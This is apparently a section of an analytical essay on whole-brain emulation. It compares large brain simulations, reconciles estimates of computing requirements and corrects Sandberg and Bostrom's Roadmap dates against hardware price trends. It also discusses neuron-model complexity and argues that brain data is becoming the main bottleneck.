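Researchers have run models large enough to compare with these estimates. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated network with as many neurons as a human brain. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) announced that a Japanese and American team had simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer. A third model, CerebroSim, has the most synapses of the three.

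| | Lu and colleagues | Mouse cortex | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Detail per neuron | One voltage | Hundreds of compartments | One voltage |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes | 18,432 nodes |
| Slowdown against real time | 65 to 119 times | Up to 32 times | Not reported |

The slowdown in Lu and colleagues' simulation depended on how active the network was. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. All three rates are well above a real brain's average of about one spike per second or less. But quadrupling the activity less than doubled the running time, so much of the running time has little to do with spikes. Extending the trend in a straight line down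 to one spike per second still gives a slowdown of more than 50 times.

Lu and colleagues also gave up some accuracy for speed by updating the neurons only once per millisecond. Over one simulated second, the voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter. The error grew in longer runs.

The mouse simulation is the most useful check on the Roadmap's level 5, because it divides neurons into compartments. One second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute, Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the simulation, about 2% of what Fugaku can do. If both figures describe the same run, real time would take:

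7.3 × 10^15 × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

That is about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The Roadmap's estimate is 10^22 FLOP/s and assumes far more compartments per neuron. The comparison is rough because most human neurons are small cerebellar cells that should take less computation to model than a mouse's cortical neurons, while large human neurons may take more. Still, it suggests that the level 5 estimate is about right for a model of that kind.

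CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of the combined peak speed of the nodes it used, as one would expect of a program that spends most of its time fetching data. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time it covered. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much slower than real time the simulation ran, or how much computing power the model would need to run in real time.

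### Why none of these is an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues say that even a minimal brain emulation must include nearly all of the neurons and an accurate synapse-by-synapse map of their connections. None of the three models has such a map. The mouse model covers only the cortex. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections because the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring is about a cubic millimetre.

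Lu and colleagues used MRI scans of one member of their team, so their model has some connection to a particular person. But an MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks, and a block of cortex in their model contains over 800,000 neurons. Researchers can use the scan to estimate how strongly two blocks are connected, but they can't use it to tell which neurons connect to each other.

To set the synapse strengths, they fitted a smaller model of 200 million neurons to the person's brain activity, then drew the full model's values at random from the resulting distributions. The fitted model's activity correlated at 0.93 with the person's resting brain scans. When the person rated pictures, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. These scans measure blood oxygen averaged over huge numbers of neurons, and many differently wired networks could produce similar averages.

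CerebroSim also takes its broad layout from brain scans, but draws the individual synapses at random and keeps them fixed. The program can therefore save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. It does this by running a random number generator from the same starting value each time. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

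In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors by regenerating the synapses with a random number generator instead of storing them, although one second of activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom called that model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". An emulation would have to store each synapse individually, because a random number generator can't reproduce a particular person's synapses. It would also have to store every change that learning makes to them, whereas a regenerated synapse is the same each time.

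At the Roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would take up 1.4 to 2.6 petabytes. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, but only 1.5 petabytes of it is fast, so it could hold a scanned brain's synapses but would probably have to fetch many of them from slower memory. Nobody has scanned a whole human brain at the level of synapses. The largest piece imaged in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

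## Why the estimates differ, and what this means for timing

Much of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from a modeling choice about how often to update each synapse, rather than from disagreement about biology. One setting in Carlsmith's range assumes 10^14 synapses, one spike per second at each and 10 operations per spike, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom also allowed 10 operations per update for their spiking network, but they assumed ten times as many synapses and updated each one a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike had arrived, which gives 10^19.

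### From 10^15 to 10^25, one factor at a time

| Change | Factor | Running total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's setting | | 10^15 |
| 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Updates every millisecond instead of at each spike | 1,000 | 10^19 |
| Compartments with ion-channel equations | 1,000 | 10^22 |
| Ten times as many compartments, with 100 chemicals in each | 1,000 | 10^25 |

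Better counts of synapses would settle the factor of 10. The estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses already reduces it to a factor of between two and three. The factor of 1,000 for updating comes from a software choice, and event-driven updating avoids it without leaving out any biology. Simple model neurons would add roughly another 10^15 FLOP/s.

An efficiently programmed spiking network of the whole brain might therefore need little more computing power than Carlsmith thinks is enough to match the brain's abilities. Emulation would need far more computing power only if it had to include more than simple neurons and synapses.

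The step to 10^22 comes from added biological detail, but it may be ten times too large. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating a compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond, then multiply by 10,000 time steps per second, although a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. Multiplying by 1,000 instead gives 10^21, which agrees better with the corrected figure from their appendix and with the simulation of the mouse cortex.

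The estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s depends on updating every chemical concentration 10,000 times per second. If the concentrations change slowly enough to need only ten updates per second, updating the same 10^18 concentrations takes 10^22 FLOP/s.

The published maximum of 10^28 comes from a 2006 estimate by Jack Tuszynski, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among older figures. He made a more unusual assumption, treating the protein units of microtubules, the fibres that stiffen cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond.

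### How complicated a model neuron has to be

The main dispute is about dendrites. The 2021 study that used a deep artificial network to imitate one cortical neuron is still important evidence that simple model neurons leave out too much (published version reprinted in Beniaguev, 2023, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*). The network imitated the neuron well even on inputs very different from its training data. Most of the complexity came from how the dendrites' shape interacts with NMDA receptors, which can make a branch respond disproportionately when many of its synapses are active together.

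A deep network may still be an inefficient way to describe a neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) modelled the same neuron to the same standard of accuracy with 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch does, needed 8,000.

Assuming two operations per parameter per millisecond, the savings for 86 billion neurons are large:

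| Model of one cortical neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 10 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| Spieler and colleagues, standard version | 53,000 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Spieler and colleagues, branched version | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

So the strongest argument for a requirement near 10^21 now supports a figure about three orders of magnitude lower. But the smaller models don't support using the simplest neuron models either. They needed 10 to 20 internal quantities that fade over time, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one, and accuracy fell significantly when Spieler and colleagues simplified how the inputs combine. Even the 8,000-parameter version needs about 16 times the most computation that Carlsmith allowed per neuron.

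Both studies imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, so neither directly measured how complicated a real neuron is. They also did not test whether small errors in each neuron would add up across a network. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) extends the work from single neurons to networks. Its design lets researchers vary the number of neurons, their complexity and their connections separately. This can help show how much complexity is useful for computation, which is more relevant to matching the brain's performance on tasks than to copying a brain.

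Some biological detail may also be safe to leave out. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of the excitatory synapses on a cortical neuron have almost no effect on the voltage at its cell body, so a model could perhaps drop them. But he suggests that they may be a reserve that strengthens when the neuron has to change. If so, a model that learns would need them.

The best evidence that simple neuron models can be enough comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of its whole brain, about 140,000 neurons, using the real wiring diagram. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how they fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. This suggests that simple neuron models can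 be enough for some circuits if the wiring is accurate. But most of the model's neurons did not fire during the feeding test, and the model did not reproduce flight, learning or courtship. Flies also lack the large pyramidal neurons that caused problems in the single-neuron studies.

A human-scale model of the cerebellum gives weaker support. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons that reproduced a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The firing rates of its Purkinje cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 seen in animals. Many other models could have passed the same test, because that range is wide and the model's connections were drawn from statistical distributions.

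### An experiment that could settle it

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy of collecting wiring, molecular data and activity recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Researchers could then build several models of one animal from the same wiring diagram, starting with simple neurons and adding compartments, neuromodulators and glia in turn. They would test each model's predictions against activity and behaviour not used to fit it, including the effects of switching chosen neurons on or off. A detail is worth keeping if leaving it out makes the predictions worse by more than the animal's own variation from trial to trial.

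Part of this already exists for the larval zebrafish. In the ZAPBench benchmark, models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the preceding 10 seconds. Researchers have also scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. But the activity recordings have only about one reading per second, which is too slow to test whether a model gets the timing of individual spikes right.

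Success in a fish would not settle the question for human cortex. A test closer to the human case could use the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex for which researchers have both recordings and images of the wiring. Human proofreaders had fully checked only about 2% of its roughly 100,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

### The Roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends in the price of computing to estimate when $1 million would buy the computing power they thought each model needed to run in real time. On the fast trend, based on supercomputers, a dollar buys ten times as much computing power every 3.7 years. On the slow trend, based on ordinary computers, the same increase takes 6.4 years.

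Their dates for the fast trend contain an error. They start from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, as if it had cost $1 million. Elsewhere in the same document they put its cost at about $100 million. Their own formula gives dates seven or eight years later:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Fast trend, as printed | Fast trend, corrected | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
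| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |

Emulating the metabolome takes ten million times as much computation as emulating a spiking network, which delays the date by about 25 years on the fast trend and 45 on the slow one. The disagreement over the number of synapses matters little by comparison, since a factor of ten moves the date by only four to six years.

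A larger budget or a slower emulation brings the dates forward. A billion-dollar project could start 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. An emulation that ran a hundred times slower than real time would save another 7 to 13 years.

### What hardware has done since 2008

For 64-bit arithmetic, the slow trend has turned out to be much closer. El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million. That makes about 2.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, against 10^7 for Roadrunner:

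280-fold gain in 16 years = tenfold every 6.5 years

Allowing for inflation would shorten this to about six years. If the fast trend had held, a machine of El Capitan's price would have had roughly 75 times El Capitan's computing power. Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith lists at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for $1 billion, implies an even slower trend, at 7.5 years, though its price includes the cost of developing the technology.

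The speed of the largest machines has also grown more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. They found that speeds in the TOP500 lists up to 2008 grew tenfold every 3.7 to 3.9 years, but from Roadrunner to El Capitan, a tenfold increase took about five years.

At 16-bit precision, however, hardware was close to the fast trend, which predicts that 10^18 FLOP/s would cost $100 million in 2019. Ten thousand V100s, the chip Carlsmith used as an example, would have had a combined rating of 10^18 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million at the price he quoted in 2020. This overstates what $100 million would buy, because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and uses rated speed, while brain models spend most of their time waiting for data. Chip designers also can't keep making gains by lowering precision for long, since they have already reached 4-bit numbers.

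If the price of 64-bit computing keeps falling tenfold every 6.5 years, $1 billion will buy 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2047 and 10^25 in the mid-2060s. Existing hardware could already run a spiking network. xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, has a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, ten times what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate their human-scale models need.

### A forecast that includes more than hardware

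An emulation also needs a scanned brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined these requirements by generating 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, the computer drew:

- a level of detail, usually close to electrophysiology
- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for the price of computing, which eventually levels off
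- a date for the start of serious scanning research, within 30 years, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take

The emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready. Among the scenarios in which it arrived at all, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computing never became cheap enough.

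The result depends heavily on how the price of computing develops. With a different set of historical data, the median moved to 2059, and neuroscience became the most common obstacle. With a curve that follows the slower long-run trend and never levels off, the median moved to 2115. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. There was little evidence for his scanning and neuroscience times in particular, so the forecast is more useful for showing how the requirements interact than for its median date.

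The order in which the requirements are met also affects what follows. If hardware comes last, the first emulation will probably be expensive, and people will have had years of warning from animal emulations. If neuroscience comes last, computing may already be so cheap that people can run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

### Brain data as the bottleneck

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of brain data a more fundamental limit than hardware, and Schons agrees. The worm *C. elegans* shows why. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Schons estimates that each neuron needs up to 10 million operations per second, so simulating all of them would take at most 3 × 10^9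 operations per second, a trivial load for a modern chip. Yet nobody has a convincing emulation of the worm, partly because the best recordings cover only about half its neurons, and only while it is held still.

The shortage is far worse for humans. The largest recordings of individual neurons cover about a million cells, each read roughly once per second. Reading every neuron in a human brain 200 times per second would produce 17 trillion measurements per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of this kind will never be feasible, so modellers would have to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules. Some evidence suggests this can work, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, but nobody has done it for a whole brain.

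Mapping the wiring is also too expensive. Schons calculates that a human map would have to cost about one cent per neuron to keep the total near $1 billion. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

Schons expects emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He considers the human date uncertain by 20 to 50 years. His budget assumes large savings, because he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

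The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. This adds little independent support, since its article reports on the work of Schons, Zanichelli and their co-authors, one of whom is at the institute.

### When computing could become the limit again

The claim that data is the bottleneck assumes fairly simple neurons. Schons pairs his late-2040s date with a requirement of about 10^19 FLOP/s. If an emulation needs 10^22, affordable 64-bit hardware would arrive around the same time as his brain data. If it needs 10^25, the hardware would arrive about twenty years later. More detail would also make the data harder to collect, so both could come later if chemistry turns out to matter.

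Computing power could also be the limiting factor for a simpler model, because the estimates leave out the work of fitting its parameters. In machine learning, fitting a model can take far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs 10^10 operations to classify an image but took 10^19 to train. Fitting a brain model might take far less if its builders can read most of the parameters directly from a scan. If they have to find the parameters by running the whole model repeatedly, a computer just fast enough for one emulation in real time would be much too slow.

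AI has already shortened the expected time for one step, mapping the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google that cuts the human proofreading needed by a factor of about 80. The other reasons are better ways of enlarging and labelling brain tissue.

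Schons doubts that AI will speed up the rest as much. Researchers still have to prepare tissue, operate microscopes and record from living animals, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can do this. He also points to the cost of equipment, skills learned only in the laboratory, and dozens of interdependent steps. But these physical steps don't obviously take decades. Expanding and imaging a tissue sample takes less than a week, and a well-funded project could process many samples in parallel. Much of the expected time would go to improving instruments and models and to repeated trial and error, all of which AI could speed up. AI could help much less with the lack of any method for recording a whole human brain.
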